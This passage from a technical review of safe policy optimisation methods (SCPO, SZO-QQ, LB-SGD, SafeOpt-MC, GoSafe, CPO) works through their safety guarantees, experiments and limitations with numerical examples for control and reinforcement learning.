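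Basing the guarantee on measurement instead of the bound makes the safety claim much better supported but less distinctive. Any method that measures a candidate before accepting it gets the same guarantee, even if it proposes random steps or keeps halving the raw update. Solving a QCQP is then justified only if it finds better candidates or needs fewer measurements.

Cao and colleagues defend the guess for ℓ by arguing that training starts at the backup controller and stays local, where they find the curvature of g more stable. They don't report measurements of the curvature, and this defence applies less as the policy improves on the backup controller.

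Recentring can break another condition of the proof, that every update in the bank lies within the trust-region radius r. Suppose the bank holds an update of length r and SCPO then accepts a step of length r in the opposite direction. The cached policy is now 2r away from the current one, so the assumption no longer covers its error allowance. The published algorithm drops the oldest entries when the bank is full, but it doesn't drop entries for being too far away, and r isn't among its listed inputs. Removing every cached update longer than r would be an easy fix. If these updates stay in the bank, they can lead to bad candidates, but the acceptance check still prevents SCPO from accepting a policy that measured unsafe.

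That last statement depends on exact measurements, which the paper's deterministic systems provide. With random scores, an unsafe policy could pass by chance, and the risk would grow with each candidate tested in a round, because SCPO keeps proposing candidates until one passes.

The guarantee does not cover trial policies, which include every raw update and every rejected candidate. Keeping a physical robot safe during these trials requires a method that also restricts which policies it tests.

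### Why the loss falls

The projected update can point in a very different direction from the raw one, so it isn't obvious that it still reduces the loss. The proof that it does uses a basic fact about projections. Let p be the point of a convex set nearest to some point a outside it. Seen from p, the direction to a and the direction to any other point of the set form an angle of at least 90 degrees. The set of allowed steps contains the zero step, so this holds for the direction from p back to zero, which gives

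a · p ≥ ‖p‖².

Here a is the raw update −η∇L(θ) and p is the projected update Δθ*. Dividing by η gives

−∇L(θ) · Δθ* ≥ ‖Δθ*‖²/η.

The right-hand side is positive unless the projected update is zero, so the loss initially falls along any nonzero projected update. In the two-parameter example, the raw update was (0.1, 0.3) and the projected update was about (−0.094, 0.149). Their dot product is 0.035, slightly more than the projected update's squared length of 0.031, so the inequality holds.

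A step that is too long can raise the loss even in a direction that lowers it at first. SCPO therefore adds a backtracking line search, which multiplies the step by a factor τ and shrinks τ until the loss falls by at least a set fraction of ‖Δθ*‖²τ/η. If the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most M, the curvature can add at most Mτ²‖Δθ*‖²/2 to the loss. This term shrinks with the square of τ, while the first-order decrease shrinks only in proportion to τ, so the search always ends. Shortening the step doesn't break the safety constraint, since the allowed steps form a convex set that contains zero.

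The loss therefore falls in every round with a nonzero step, and if it has a lower bound, its values converge, though not necessarily to the loss of the best safe policy. As long as every entry of g is strictly negative, the projected update is zero only if the raw update is zero. At the boundary, however, the projected update can be zero even when better safe policies exist, as it was at (1, 0) without the cached inward update, and the theorem does not rule out a run stalling there.

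The theorem also assumes exact values of the loss. In the regression experiment, the loss is estimated from 64 fresh random samples per epoch, and a decrease on those samples doesn't guarantee a decrease in the true average. In the control experiment, the loss is averaged over the states the policy visits, so comparing a shortened step with the current policy would require running the shortened policy too. The published algorithm runs the line search before it measures g.

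### Lyapunov conditions as constraints

No rollout can confirm that a system stays within its limits forever and ends up at the target, because every rollout is finite. A Lyapunov function reduces this claim to a condition that can be tested on single steps. It is a function V of the state that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, somewhat like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If V falls at every step by an amount that depends on the distance to the target, the state has to approach the target.

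SCPO starts with a Lyapunov function for the backup controller on a region Ω of states. The backup controller reduces V by at least α(‖x − x_e‖) from each state x in Ω, where x_e is the target and α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. At every x in Ω, the learned policy must keep its action within the limits, keep the next state x⁺ in Ω, and satisfy

V(x⁺) − V(x) + (1 − γ) α(‖x − x_e‖) ≤ 0.

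The parameter γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) is the fraction of the backup controller's guaranteed progress that the learned policy may give up. Each condition at each state becomes an entry of g. If all the conditions hold, standard Lyapunov theory implies that the system never leaves Ω and that the target is stable. SCPO applies the induction argument to these entries, which gives stability for every accepted policy, not just the last one.

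For example, let the system be x⁺ = x + u, with the backup controller u = −0.5x and V(x) = x². The backup controller halves x, so V falls by 0.75x². With γ = 0.6, the learned policy must reduce V by at least 40% of this, or 0.3x². A policy u = −kx gives x⁺ = (1 − k)x and meets the condition if (1 − k)² ≤ 0.7, so k must be between about 0.16 and 1.84. This range includes k = 1, which reaches the target in one step, so the constraint allows policies that do much better than the backup controller.

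Close to the target, the required decrease and the allowed deviation both shrink to zero. Cao and colleagues avoid this difficulty by switching off the neural network inside a small ball around the target, where the backup controller acts alone.

The stability theorem requires the conditions to hold at every state in Ω, but SCPO tests only some of those states, so an accepted policy is certain to meet the conditions only at the tested ones. The control experiment in the first version used a 50 × 50 grid of test states. The revision describes a curated set of safety-critical scenarios as a "tractable surrogate for exhaustive verification" and leaves the design of such sets to future work.

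The gap could be large near the target, which is the origin. The state in the experiment has two components, each between −15 and 15, and the network is active everywhere except within 0.01 of the origin. If an even 50 × 50 grid covers this range, neighbouring points are about 0.6 apart and the closest to the origin are about 0.4 away. The grid then includes no test states between 0.01 and 0.4 from the origin, where the margins are thinnest.

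One could close such gaps by bounding how fast each condition changes from state to state and requiring a correspondingly larger margin at the tested points. A finer grid would reduce the margin needed but soon becomes impractical. Fifty values per axis give 2,500 states in two dimensions and over 15 billion in six, the number needed to describe the position and velocity of an object in space. Even 2,500 states with two conditions each add 5,000 quadratic constraints to the QCQP. Testing them also means starting the system in 2,500 chosen states, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible with a real machine.

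### The regression experiment

The first of the two experiments involves no control. It is the one with the output limit of ±1.4, which SCPO checks at 64 evenly spaced inputs between −3 and 3. The network has to fit the curve

f(x) = sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(7x)

which breaks the limit and peaks at about 1.95 near x = 0.28, in the range where training samples are common, so fitting it well means violating the constraint. The backup "controller" outputs zero everywhere. Each epoch draws 64 values of x from a standard normal distribution and uses the mean squared error as the loss.

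The trained network followed f where f was within the limit, levelled off at ±1.4 elsewhere, and did not violate the limit at any tested input. Cao and colleagues also trained a network with no projection and a soft penalty, which adds λ times the total violation over the 64 test inputs to the loss. With λ = 1, this network broke the limit. They conclude that a penalty doesn't guarantee strict satisfaction of the limit and needs tuning. Both points are correct in general, but testing one value of λ doesn't show how well a tuned penalty would have done, and SCPO also has settings, including the bank size, the step size, the radius r and the factor κ.

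The 64 test inputs are about 0.095 apart. The curve f has a slope of up to 11, and a network that steep could rise by about 0.52 and fall back between two neighbouring inputs. To rule out violations at all inputs, SCPO would have to enforce a limit of 0.88 at the tested inputs, well below 1.4. The trained curve levels off smoothly, so any violation between the inputs is probably small.

The experiment also violates the smoothness assumption. Its metric, |π(x)| − 1.4, has a corner where π(x) = 0. At the start of training the network outputs zero for every input, so all 64 entries of g are at their corners, where g has no gradient and no finite ℓ satisfies the assumption. This does no harm in practice because the margin is largest there, and writing π(x) ≤ 1.4 and −π(x) ≤ 1.4 as separate constraints would remove the corner. The formula for the violation score also misuses the absolute value.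 It averages the absolute values of all the entries of g, which would give the backup controller a score of 1.4 even though it violates nothing, so presumably only positive entries are meant to count.

The regression constraint isn't a black box either. Just passing the network's output through 1.4 · tanh would satisfy it for all inputs. The experiment illustrates how the projection works, but it can't show that anyone needs the projection.

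### Imitating a harmful expert

The second experiment uses a double integrator, which is roughly a cart on a frictionless track with a controller that sets its acceleration. Time advances in steps of 0.1, position and velocity must each stay within ±15, and clipping keeps the acceleration within ±1. A cart moving faster than about 5.5 at the middle of the track can't stop before the edge under any controller. The quality of a controller therefore depends partly on how many of the other starting states it can handle while keeping the cart within these limits.

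The backup controller is a clipped linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard linear controller that minimises the sum over time of the squared state and the squared input. The Lyapunov function V is the value of this sum when the backup controller runs from a given state. Under the backup controller, V falls at each step by exactly that step's term in the sum, which is at least the squared distance to the target. Checking the decrease condition therefore means taking one step with the learned policy, then running the backup controller from the resulting state to compute V there.

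SCPO trains the policy to imitate a deliberately bad "expert" in the states that the policy visits. The expert's action is −2 times the sum of position and velocity, plus a random perturbation fixed for each state, with the result clipped to ±1. The expert is aggressive and erratic, and it fails to reach the target from a substantial part of the state space.

Cao and colleagues report that the learned policy moved towards the expert's behaviour but could still stabilise the system from the region where the backup controller could. They show trajectories from one starting state, with the learned policy at epoch 16, and a map of the starting states from which the learned policy and the expert reach the target. The map is important because an unconstrained imitator that copied the expert well would have lost part of the backup controller's region. A policy that never changed from the backup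 controller would also keep that region, so the evidence that the policy learned something useful comes from the trajectories.

It is also unclear what "useful" would mean here, since a lower loss means a closer match to a bad controller. The paper's control problem is to minimise a total cost, but the paper doesn't report that cost for the learned policy. For the quadratic cost that defines V, the learned policy could improve little on the LQR, which is already optimal wherever its inputs don't hit the limits. The experiment therefore shows that SCPO can resist harmful updates, but leaves open whether it can turn a cautious controller into a clearly better one.

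### Missing comparisons

Both experiments use supervised losses, whose gradients are easy to compute, and have no reward to maximise. A reinforcement-learning loss would make the gradients and the line search's comparisons noisy. Neither experiment is a standard safe reinforcement-learning benchmark, and the projection is compared with only one other method, the soft penalty in the regression task.

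Comparing SCPO with a gradient-based method would show how much SCPO loses by ignoring the gradient of g. PCPO, a projection method from 2020, would be a natural choice. As *CSPO* (2026) describes it, PCPO takes the best reward step within a trust region, then, if the result breaks the cost limit, projects it onto policies that meet an estimate of that limit. SCPO also steps first and projects afterwards, but PCPO measures distance between policies rather than between weights, and it uses cost estimates for individual actions. Both methods could run on the same rollouts in a task with a stochastic policy and an expected cost.

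More seriously, the paper has no ablation comparing SCPO with plain backtracking, which is far simpler than solving a QCQP. The worked examples in the previous section favoured backtracking in some situations and SCPO in others, and only experiments can show how often each situation arises in a large network. Those experiments would have to give both methods the same number of measurements and compare the losses they reach, but the paper doesn't report how many candidates SCPO rejected or how many measurements it used.

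No independent replication or direct follow-up of SCPO appears to have been published by October 2026. In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) improve safety in increments instead of projecting onto a feasible region. Their method first computes an improved policy that isn't restricted to the form of a neural network and is guaranteed to move closer to the safe set, then trains the network to copy it. They report more stable training, especially in its early stages. SCPO skips those stages by requiring a safe controller at the outset, so it can't be used for tasks where none is available.

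### A proposed source of new directions

To overcome SCPO's main limitation, that the projection generates no new directions, its authors propose changing the loss so that the raw update itself takes safety into account. They would do this with an earlier method of their own. Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, add a "safety critic" to the imitation loss:

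‖π(y) − π_expert(x)‖² − λ log p(x⁺).

x is the state, y is what the policy observes, such as a camera image, and p(x⁺) is the estimated probability that some controller could still bring the system from the next state to its target without a violation. The second term is small when the next state is almost certainly safe and grows rapidly as p approaches zero. One neural network predicts the next state and another estimates p, so the expression has a gradient.

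The labels for training p come from rollouts. If a run reaches the target, every state along it must have been safe. The early states of a failed run may also have been safe, before a later mistake. The method therefore discards any state from a failed run that lies inside the convex hull of nearby states from successful runs, and labels the rest unsafe. In simulated racing, the policies broke fewer constraints and drove more consistently than a baseline, both with full knowledge of the state and with images.

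In the two-parameter example, the current policy was (1, 0), on the boundary, and the raw update (0.1, 0.3) pointed slightly outwards. Suppose the critic's gradient adds an inward component of (−0.2, 0). The raw update becomes (−0.1, 0.3) and moves the policy to (0.9, 0.3), where g = −0.10. This policy is safe without projection, and to first order it keeps 80% of the loss reduction predicted for the original update, compared with 35% for SCPO's projected step. The size of the inward component was chosen for convenience, and a real critic might make it too small or too large.

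The remedy gives up some of SCPO's advantages. Unsafe rollouts must be collected first because the critic learns from failed runs. The remedy also brings back a weight λ that needs tuning, which was one of the objections to the soft penalty. The descent proof would cover only the modified loss, so the original loss could rise while the modified one falls. But if SCPO still measures every candidate before accepting it, a poor critic would only slow training and couldn't make an accepted policy unsafe. Cao and colleagues have not yet published a test of the combination.

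## Can the trial policies be kept safe as well?

To avoid ever running an unsafe policy, a method must establish that each policy is safe before running it. Such methods therefore start from a policy known to be safe and assume a limit on how g can vary around it. SCPO also assumes such a limit, but uses it only to choose candidates, and it runs the policy produced by the raw update whether or not that policy is safe.

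### A ball of safe policies

The simplest assumption is that g changes by at most K per unit of distance in parameter space, which makes K a Lipschitz constant of g. If θ is a safe policy, g must rise by −g(θ) to reach zero, which requires moving a distance of at least −g(θ)/K from θ. Every policy within that distance of θ is therefore safe, including policies that nobody has run.

In the one-parameter example with K = 3, the margin at θ = 0.6 is 0.64, so the radius is 0.64/3 ≈ 0.213 and every θ up to 0.813 is safe. Training can run the policy at 0.813, measure g ≈ −0.338 there and draw a new ball with a radius of 0.113. Repeating this gives 0.926, 0.974 and 0.991. Four trials get within 1% of the best safe policy without an unsafe run, whereas SCPO and backtracking ran unsafe policies on this problem.

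This only works if K is large enough. The slope of g is 2θ, which never exceeds 2 inside the safe region, so K = 2 would have been enough and K = 3 is a cautious guess. With K = 1, the first ball would have a radius of 0.64 and would allow θ = 1.24, which is unsafe (g ≈ +0.54).

The ball also limits the step equally in every direction, which is needlessly restrictive near the boundary. In the two-parameter example, where g(θ) = ‖θ‖² − 1, the policy (0.95, 0) has a margin of 0.0975, so with K = 3 the ball has radius 0.0325. The raw update (0.1, 0.3) has length 0.316, and the ball allows only a tenth of it, even though most of the update runs along the boundary, where g hardly changes.

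### Finding the slope with safe probes

Taking longer steps in the harmless directions requires knowing which directions those are. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduce a method for this, SZO-QQ, in *Safe Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization Using Quadratic Local Approximations*. It runs a few probes inside the ball rather than moving to its edge, estimates the slope of g from them, and uses that slope to certify a larger region.

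For each of the d parameters, the method runs one probe that shifts this parameter by a small distance ν and divides the change in g by ν. The resulting slope estimates form a vector v. If the gradient of g changes at a rate of at most ℓ, the smoothness constant, then v differs from the true gradient by at most √d·ℓν/2. A linear prediction for a step Δθ therefore has two sources of error, the error in v and the curvature of g:

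g(θ + Δθ) ≤ g(θ) + v·Δθ + (√d·ℓν/2)‖Δθ‖ + (ℓ/2)‖Δθ‖².

SZO-QQ simplifies this bound. Steps inside the ball are safe anyway, so only steps longer than its radius need the bound. If ν is small enough that √d·ν/2 is at most the radius, then for these longer steps the third term is at most ℓ‖Δθ‖². Guo and colleagues also round the last term up to ℓ‖Δθ‖², which gives the condition

g(θ) + v·Δθ + 2ℓ‖Δθ‖² ≤ 0.

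As in SCPO, the steps that satisfy this condition form a ball whose centre lies in the direction that decreases g. SZO-QQ then solves a QCQP, minimising the loss plus a multiple of the squared step length over this set. When the loss is linear, this is equivalent to projecting a raw update onto the set, as in SCPO.

In the one-parameter example, a probe at θ = 0.7 gives g = −0.51, so the estimated slope is 1.3. With ℓ = 2, the condition becomes −0.64 + 1.3Δθ + 4Δθ² ≤ 0, which allows a step of 0.269, compared with 0.213 for the ball with K = 3. The new policy, θ ≈ 0.869, has g ≈ −0.24. The gain isn't large, and the ball with K = 2 would have allowed a larger step of 0.32.

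The rounding causes much of the lost distance. Keeping the two error terms separate and setting ν = 0.1 gives the condition −0.64 + 1.4Δθ + Δθ² ≤ 0, which lets the policy move to θ ≈ 0.963. SCPO reached the same point when its bank held an update of 0.1 alongside the raw update. In that example, the unsafe run at θ = 1.2 added no useful information beyond what the short, safe probe supplied.

Using the slope helps much more when the policy can move in several directions. From the policy (0.95, 0), with probes 0.023 apart, SZO-QQ's safe set has a radius of about 0.29. Moving to the point in this set nearest the raw update gives the policy (0.924, 0.188), where g ≈ −0.11. To first order, this step achieves 54% of the loss reduction predicted for the full raw update, compared with 10% for the Lipschitz ball. Guo and colleagues give a similar example with one variable and a starting point of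 1.49, just inside a boundary at 1.5. The Lipschitz ball around this point extends from about 1.484 to 1.496, and the quadratic set from 1.15 to 1.4998. Their objective improves as the variable falls, which is the direction in which the quadratic set extends much further.

These safety arguments don't require g to be convex, but the convergence proof does. Guo and colleagues prove that the objective values converge to the minimum for convex problems with a strictly safe starting point and a few regularity conditions, though optimizing a neural-network policy is rarely a convex problem.

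Like any finite-difference method, this one needs at least one probe per parameter in every round. With 10,000 parameters and 100 rollouts per probe, one step takes a million rollouts.

The preprint's choice of the probe spacing ν can also put probes outside the ball, where they are not allowed. It sets ν to at most 2/√d times the radius, which satisfies the condition used in the derivation but can exceed the radius when there are fewer than four parameters. In the one-parameter example with K = 3, the spacing would be 0.427, and the first probe would run the policy at θ ≈ 1.027, where g ≈ +0.05. *Safe Zeroth-Order Optimization Using Linear Programs* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) limits the spacing to 1/√d times the radius, which keeps the probes inside the ball for any number of parameters.

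Their newer method, SZO-LP, needs less computation per round. SZO-QQ solves a QCQP containing every constraint, which is slow when there are hundreds. SZO-LP first chooses a direction by solving a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. This program includes only the safety constraints close to being violated. The direction has to reduce the loss and lower each of these constraint functions at a rate of at least 2ε, where ε is a tolerance that shrinks during training. SZO-LP then moves along this direction, using the quadratic safe set to decide how far.

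Suppose the loss gradient at (0.95, 0) is (−0.1, −0.3) and ε = 0.1. With exact slopes, the linear program selects the direction (−0.105, 0.895), which is almost parallel to the boundary but points slightly inwards. The inward component preserves the margin for later rounds, whereas a method that always steps to the edge of its safe set soon has very little room to probe. On a power-grid problem with 11 variables and 158 constraints, Guo and colleagues report that SZO-LP needed less computing time and fewer measurements than the alternatives. SZO-LP still takes one probe per parameter, and they do not establish how many rounds it needs to reach a given accuracy.

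### Staying away from the boundary with a barrier

One can also keep a margin by changing the loss. A logarithmic barrier adds a term that grows to infinity as g approaches zero from below:

B(θ) = L(θ) − μ log(−g(θ)),

with one such term per constraint. The weight μ determines how strongly the barrier pushes. In the one-parameter example, the barrier loss is −1.5θ − μ log(1 − θ²). Its minimum is at θ ≈ 0.936 for μ = 0.1 and at θ ≈ 0.993 for μ = 0.01, so reducing μ during training moves the solution towards the boundary from the safe side.

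A barrier doesn't guarantee safety by itself, because a gradient step can jump over it. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2024), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this with a step size that depends on the current margin. Let a = −g(θ) be the margin and s the slope of g along the step. Their method, LB-SGD, limits the length of the step to

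a / (2|s| + √(aℓ)).

By the same quadratic bound that SCPO and SZO-QQ use, such a step uses up at most half of the margin. The method also applies a second limit so that the barrier loss falls. At θ = 0.6 with μ = 0.1, the margin is 0.64 and the slope is 1.2, so the step can be at most 0.181. The second limit is looser here, so the policy moves the full 0.181, to θ ≈ 0.781. This is less than SZO-QQ achieves, but LB-SGD has no optimization problem to solve. At θ = 0.95, beyond the minimum of the barrier loss, the gradient changes sign and pushes the policy back inwards.

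LB-SGD doesn't need one probe per parameter either. It draws random directions from a sphere, as many as the budget allows, though fewer directions give a rougher gradient. A Gaussian distribution is more usual, but Usmanova and colleagues avoid it because a Gaussian sample can land arbitrarily far away, in the unsafe region. They limit the sphere's radius with a formula like the one for the step length, so the probes are safe too.

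Of these methods, LB-SGD is the first to allow for noisy measurements. It replaces the measured margin with a lower confidence bound. Suppose one measurement of g has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the method averages 25 of them to reduce this to 0.02. For an error probability of 1%, the formula subtracts 0.02 × √ln(100) ≈ 0.043 from the margin. A margin of 0.64 only falls to about 0.60, but a margin of 0.04 becomes negative, so the method can no longer certify any step. Usmanova and colleagues split the permitted error probability over all constraints and rounds, which lets them prove that, with a chosen overall probability, every policy LB-SGD runs is safe, including the probes.

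Noise does more damage through the barrier's gradient, ∇L(θ) + μ∇g(θ)/(−g(θ)). Near the boundary, this formula divides by a small, noisy number, so its error grows as 1/a² as the margin a shrinks. When the margin halves, the noise has to fall to a quarter to keep the same accuracy, which takes 16 times as many measurements.

This explains why the theoretical bounds on the number of measurements are so high. For a non-convex problem with d parameters, LB-SGD needs at most on the order of d²/ε⁷ measurements to reach a point where, up to a tolerance ε, no small safe move would lower the loss. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies this bound by ten million. The bound is d²/ε⁶ for convex problems and d²/ε⁴ for strongly convex ones, where the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. (The 2022 preprint by Usmanova and colleagues had ε⁵ instead of ε⁴ in the strongly convex case.)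 When the problem is convex and the constraints are known, a method by other researchers needs at most on the order of d²/ε³ measurements, so by this comparison, not knowing the constraints multiplies the bound by 1/ε³. All of these are upper bounds, and the methods may need fewer measurements.

The bounds also hide a constant that depends on the number of constraints. In the preprint, LB-SGD provably keeps a margin of μ times a factor that is at best 1/24 for one constraint and about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ for ten. This factor comes from a worst case in which many constraints are nearly violated at once, which may be rare. But the theory gives little reassurance for a problem like SCPO's regression task, which has 64 constraints.

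### LB-SGD in reinforcement learning

The reinforcement-learning experiments used Safety Gym, a simulated benchmark in which a robot must reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. The policy took only camera images as input and had about 588,400 parameters. Usmanova and colleagues tested three robots with five random seeds each. They first trained each robot on an easy version of the task with a large goal area, then used the resulting policy as the safe starting point for a version with a smaller goal.

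After the switch to the harder task, LB-SGD kept the average cost within its limit for all three robots, although its policies performed the task slightly less well than those trained with a Lagrangian method. The policy had 588,400 parameters, far more than any other safe black-box method has handled in these papers. But the experiment didn't test black-box optimisation, because LB-SGD obtained its gradients from LAMBDA, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and trains the policy on imagined rollouts. Differentiating through the learned model gives the slope for every parameter at once, without any probes.

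If the method used only measured values, the factor d² in the bound would be about 3.5 × 10¹¹, nearly 900 million times its value for the 20-parameter problem, the largest in the paper's black-box tests. The paper acknowledges that its safety proof does not apply to the Safety Gym runs, because a learned model can be systematically wrong and the proof's assumptions about noise may fail. The robots stayed safe in practice, but this is useful evidence only about barriers combined with learned models.

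### Modelling the safety metric

SZO-QQ and LB-SGD use only measurements close to the current policy. SafeOpt (2015) keeps every measurement and fits a statistical model of g to all of them. Its original version had only one constraint, that performance must never fall below a minimum. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended it to several constraints separate from performance and named the extension SafeOpt-MC.

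The model is a Gaussian process. It treats the values of g at different settings of θ as correlated random variables with a joint Gaussian distribution, so that measuring one policy also provides information about its neighbours. A function called the kernel defines how quickly the correlation fades with distance. After some measurements, the model has a mean and a standard deviation for g at every θ, with a small standard deviation near measured policies and a large one far from them. SafeOpt-MC counts a policy as safe if

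mean + b × standard deviation ≤ 0,

where b sets the width of the confidence interval. (Berkenkamp and colleagues use the opposite sign for g.) The first version also uses a Lipschitz constant to extend the safe set, but the version for real experiments relies on the model alone.

Suppose that in the one-parameter example b = 2, measurements are exact, g has a prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between two policies at distance x is exp(−x²/2). After the measurement at θ = 0.6, the model certifies every θ between about 0.29 and 0.91. If the next trial is θ = 0.9, where g = −0.19, the model has two points from which to estimate the trend, and the certified region extends to about 0.99. This gets as close to the boundary with one safe trial after the first as the Lipschitz ball did with four.

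SafeOpt-MC chooses its trials from two groups of certified policies. The first contains policies that might still be the best because their optimistic performance estimates exceed the highest pessimistic estimate. The second contains policies that could enlarge the safe region if their measurements turned out well. From these two groups, the method runs the policy whose estimates are most uncertain. Early on, this is usually a policy at the edge of the safe region. Because the method explores the whole region, it doesn't get stuck at a local optimum near the starting point the way a gradient method would.

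The safety theorem assumes that g isn't too irregular for the chosen kernel. A number B measures this irregularity, in the form of a norm that the kernel defines. For measurement noise of size σ and a permitted failure probability δ, the theorem uses

b = B + 4σ √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where γ is the most that the measurements so far could have revealed about the functions. With this b, all the trials are safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Berkenkamp and colleagues also prove that the method eventually finds a policy close to the best one that it could safely reach from the start, which need not be the best safe policy overall.

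### The quadrotor experiments

Berkenkamp and colleagues used their method to tune a real quadrotor, a small commercial drone. In the first experiment, the policy had two parameters, which set how hard the drone corrected its position and how strongly it damped its velocity. In each trial the drone had to move one metre sideways, and the score covered five seconds of flight. The starting controller was stable but slow, and the search range included settings that would certainly have crashed the drone.

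After 30 trials, the method had mapped performance over the whole safe region and found a controller with a fast, smooth response. None of the trials fell below the safety threshold. The flights used for scoring lasted two and a half minutes in total, which is very little for tuning a real robot. However, "unsafe" here only meant performing significantly worse than the first controller. A second experiment tuned two parameters of a nonlinear controller under separate safety constraints. The method again ran only safe settings, while an unconstrained version explored further and eventually ran an unsafe one.

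These experiments didn't use the theorem's b, which Berkenkamp and colleagues think may be too conservative for practice. In the first experiment they set b = 2, which roughly limits the failure probability of each trial instead of all trials together. They also fixed the kernel in advance, although elsewhere it is commonly fitted to the incoming data. Because those data come from trials selected using the model, the confidence intervals from a fitted kernel may not contain the true function.

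The choice of kernel therefore takes the place of K and ℓ. In the one-parameter example, suppose correlations fade half as fast, so that a distance of 2 counts as much as a distance of 1 did before. After the first measurement, the model certifies every θ up to 1.22, where g ≈ +0.50. The model's confidence is unchanged, but the next trial could be unsafe.

### More parameters

SafeOpt-MC works well for policies with two parameters but scales poorly to more, because it has to evaluate its model for every policy in a finite list of candidates. With 100 values per parameter, two parameters give 10,000 candidates and ten give 10²⁰. The computation needed to fit the model also grows with the cube of the number of measurements, and for common kernels the number of measurements can grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

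LineBO, a later method, avoids the long list by searching along one line at a time. It picks a direction, runs SafeOpt along it, moves to the best safe policy it finds, and picks another direction. This scales much better, but LineBO can get stuck near the boundary for the same reason as backtracking. When the best policy lies on the boundary, only a narrow range of directions is both safe and useful, and a random direction is less likely to fall in this range as the number of parameters grows.

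Usmanova and colleagues compared these methods on small mathematical problems. On a quadratic problem with four parameters and an optimum on the boundary of the safe region, LB-SGD took 0.8 seconds, LineBO 41 seconds and a faster heuristic version of SafeOpt 213 seconds. LB-SGD also needed fewer measurements there. On another problem, with 20 parameters, LB-SGD took under 3 seconds and LineBO more than 17 minutes. When they moved that problem's optimum into the interior of the region, LineBO no longer got stuck and could be very efficient.

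If each trial means flying a drone for five seconds, the number of measurements matters more than computing time. LB-SGD's advantage on the four-parameter quadratic came under favourable conditions. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.001, and the method took two measurements per step, far fewer than the theory requires. With noisier rollouts it would lose some of this advantage, because it is very sensitive to noise near the boundary, whereas a Gaussian process combines noisy measurements from different policies.

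SafeOpt-MC makes the best use of each trial when the policy has only a handful of parameters. LB-SGD and the SZO methods become more practical with tens of parameters, though the evidence for them comes from synthetic functions and a power-grid model. None of these methods has trained a large neural network from measured values alone. A designer who has to keep every trial safe could instead keep a conventional controller and tune only a few of its gains.

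### Safe regions that don't touch

All these methods expand outwards from a safe policy, so they can't cross an unsafe gap between safe regions. Suppose the policies with θ between −1 and 1 are safe, those between 1 and 2 are unsafe, and those between 2 and 3 are safe again and much better. A method that starts at θ = 0.6 can use a model of g to certify policies up to the boundary at 1, but measurements below 1 can't normally show that g becomes negative again beyond 2. Reaching the better policies therefore requires running an uncertified one.

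GoSafe, an extension of SafeOpt, makes such a run acceptable by monitoring the system's state and interrupting the run if necessary. It has learned from earlier safe runs a set of states from which a backup policy can still recover. If the state approaches the edge of this set, the backup policy takes over and GoSafe records the trial as a failure. If the rollout finishes without an interruption, the new policy is safe from that starting state, and GoSafe can explore outwards from that policy as it can from the original starting point.

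GoSafe resembles the action filters that replace unsafe actions during a run, but it needs its backup only for exploration, and the finished policy runs without it. GoSafe must be able to observe the state throughout the rollout, not just the value of g at the end. The violation must also be one that a timely takeover can prevent, such as a pendulum swinging too far. If the only safety signal is a judge's verdict after the rollout, nothing can trigger the takeover.

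### If the assumed limit is wrong

The guarantee for trial policies depends on choosing K, ℓ or the kernel well, which is hard when rollouts are long. Suppose each step multiplies the state by θ, and the final state must not exceed 1. A rollout of 100 steps from a state of 1 ends at θ¹⁰⁰, so for positive θ the safety metric is g(θ) = θ¹⁰⁰ − 1. Its slope is almost zero at θ = 0.9 but reaches 100 at the boundary, θ = 1, so K has to be at least 100. With K = 100, the Lipschitz ball at θ = 0.9 has a radius of 0.01, although the boundary is 0.1 away. SZO-QQ allows a slightly smaller step, 0.007, because ℓ has to be 9,900. With rollouts of 1,000 steps, K would have to be at least 1,000. A designer who measured the slope only around θ = 0.9 would choose a far smaller K and might run an unsafe policy on the next trial.

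Nobody can calculate these constants for a neural network in an unknown environment. Usmanova and colleagues argue that ℓ is easier to estimate than K for networks with smooth activation functions, because K can depend strongly on the size of the safe region. In the SZO-QQ preprint, Guo and colleagues suggest increasing the constants by some factor whenever a sample turns out to be unsafe. SCPO does much the same with ℓ, but unsafe candidates are an expected part of its search, whereas SZO-QQ is meant to prevent them. Starting with very large constants avoids unsafe samples but makes training slow.

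One response is to allow some unsafe trials but limit how many there are. SAFE-BOCP, a variant of SafeOpt, does this with online conformal prediction, which corrects a model's confidence intervals using its record of errors. Roughly, an unsafe trial widens the intervals and makes the next choices more cautious, while a series of safe trials narrows them again. This keeps the proportion of unsafe trials within a chosen limit even if the kernel is wrong, because the guarantee comes from the observed outcomes instead of the model. But the limit can't be zero. At a limit of 5%, a search with 100 trials may include five unsafe ones, which is acceptable if "unsafe" means a poor flight but not if it means a collision with a person.

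## How do gradient-based methods take a constrained step?

The methods in the last section find the slope of g by running policies near the current one. If the policy is stochastic and g is an expectation, the likelihood-ratio formula can estimate the slope for all parameters at once from rollouts of the current policy alone. But the estimate is noisy and describes g only near the current θ, so a method still has to limit the size of each update.

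### A linear limit inside a trust region

The oldest of these methods is CPO, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed for expected cumulative costs. It works with cost advantages. The cost advantage A(s, a) is the extra future cost to expect from taking action a in state s, compared with what the current policy does there on average. For any new policy θ′, an exact identity holds:

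g(θ′) = g(θ) + E[ A(s, a) ] / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and the average runs over the states and actions of the new policy. Nobody has rollouts from the new policy yet, so CPO uses the states that the current policy visits and reweights only the actions. The result is a surrogate, an estimate of the new cost that is correct to first order. CPO estimates the new reward in the same way.

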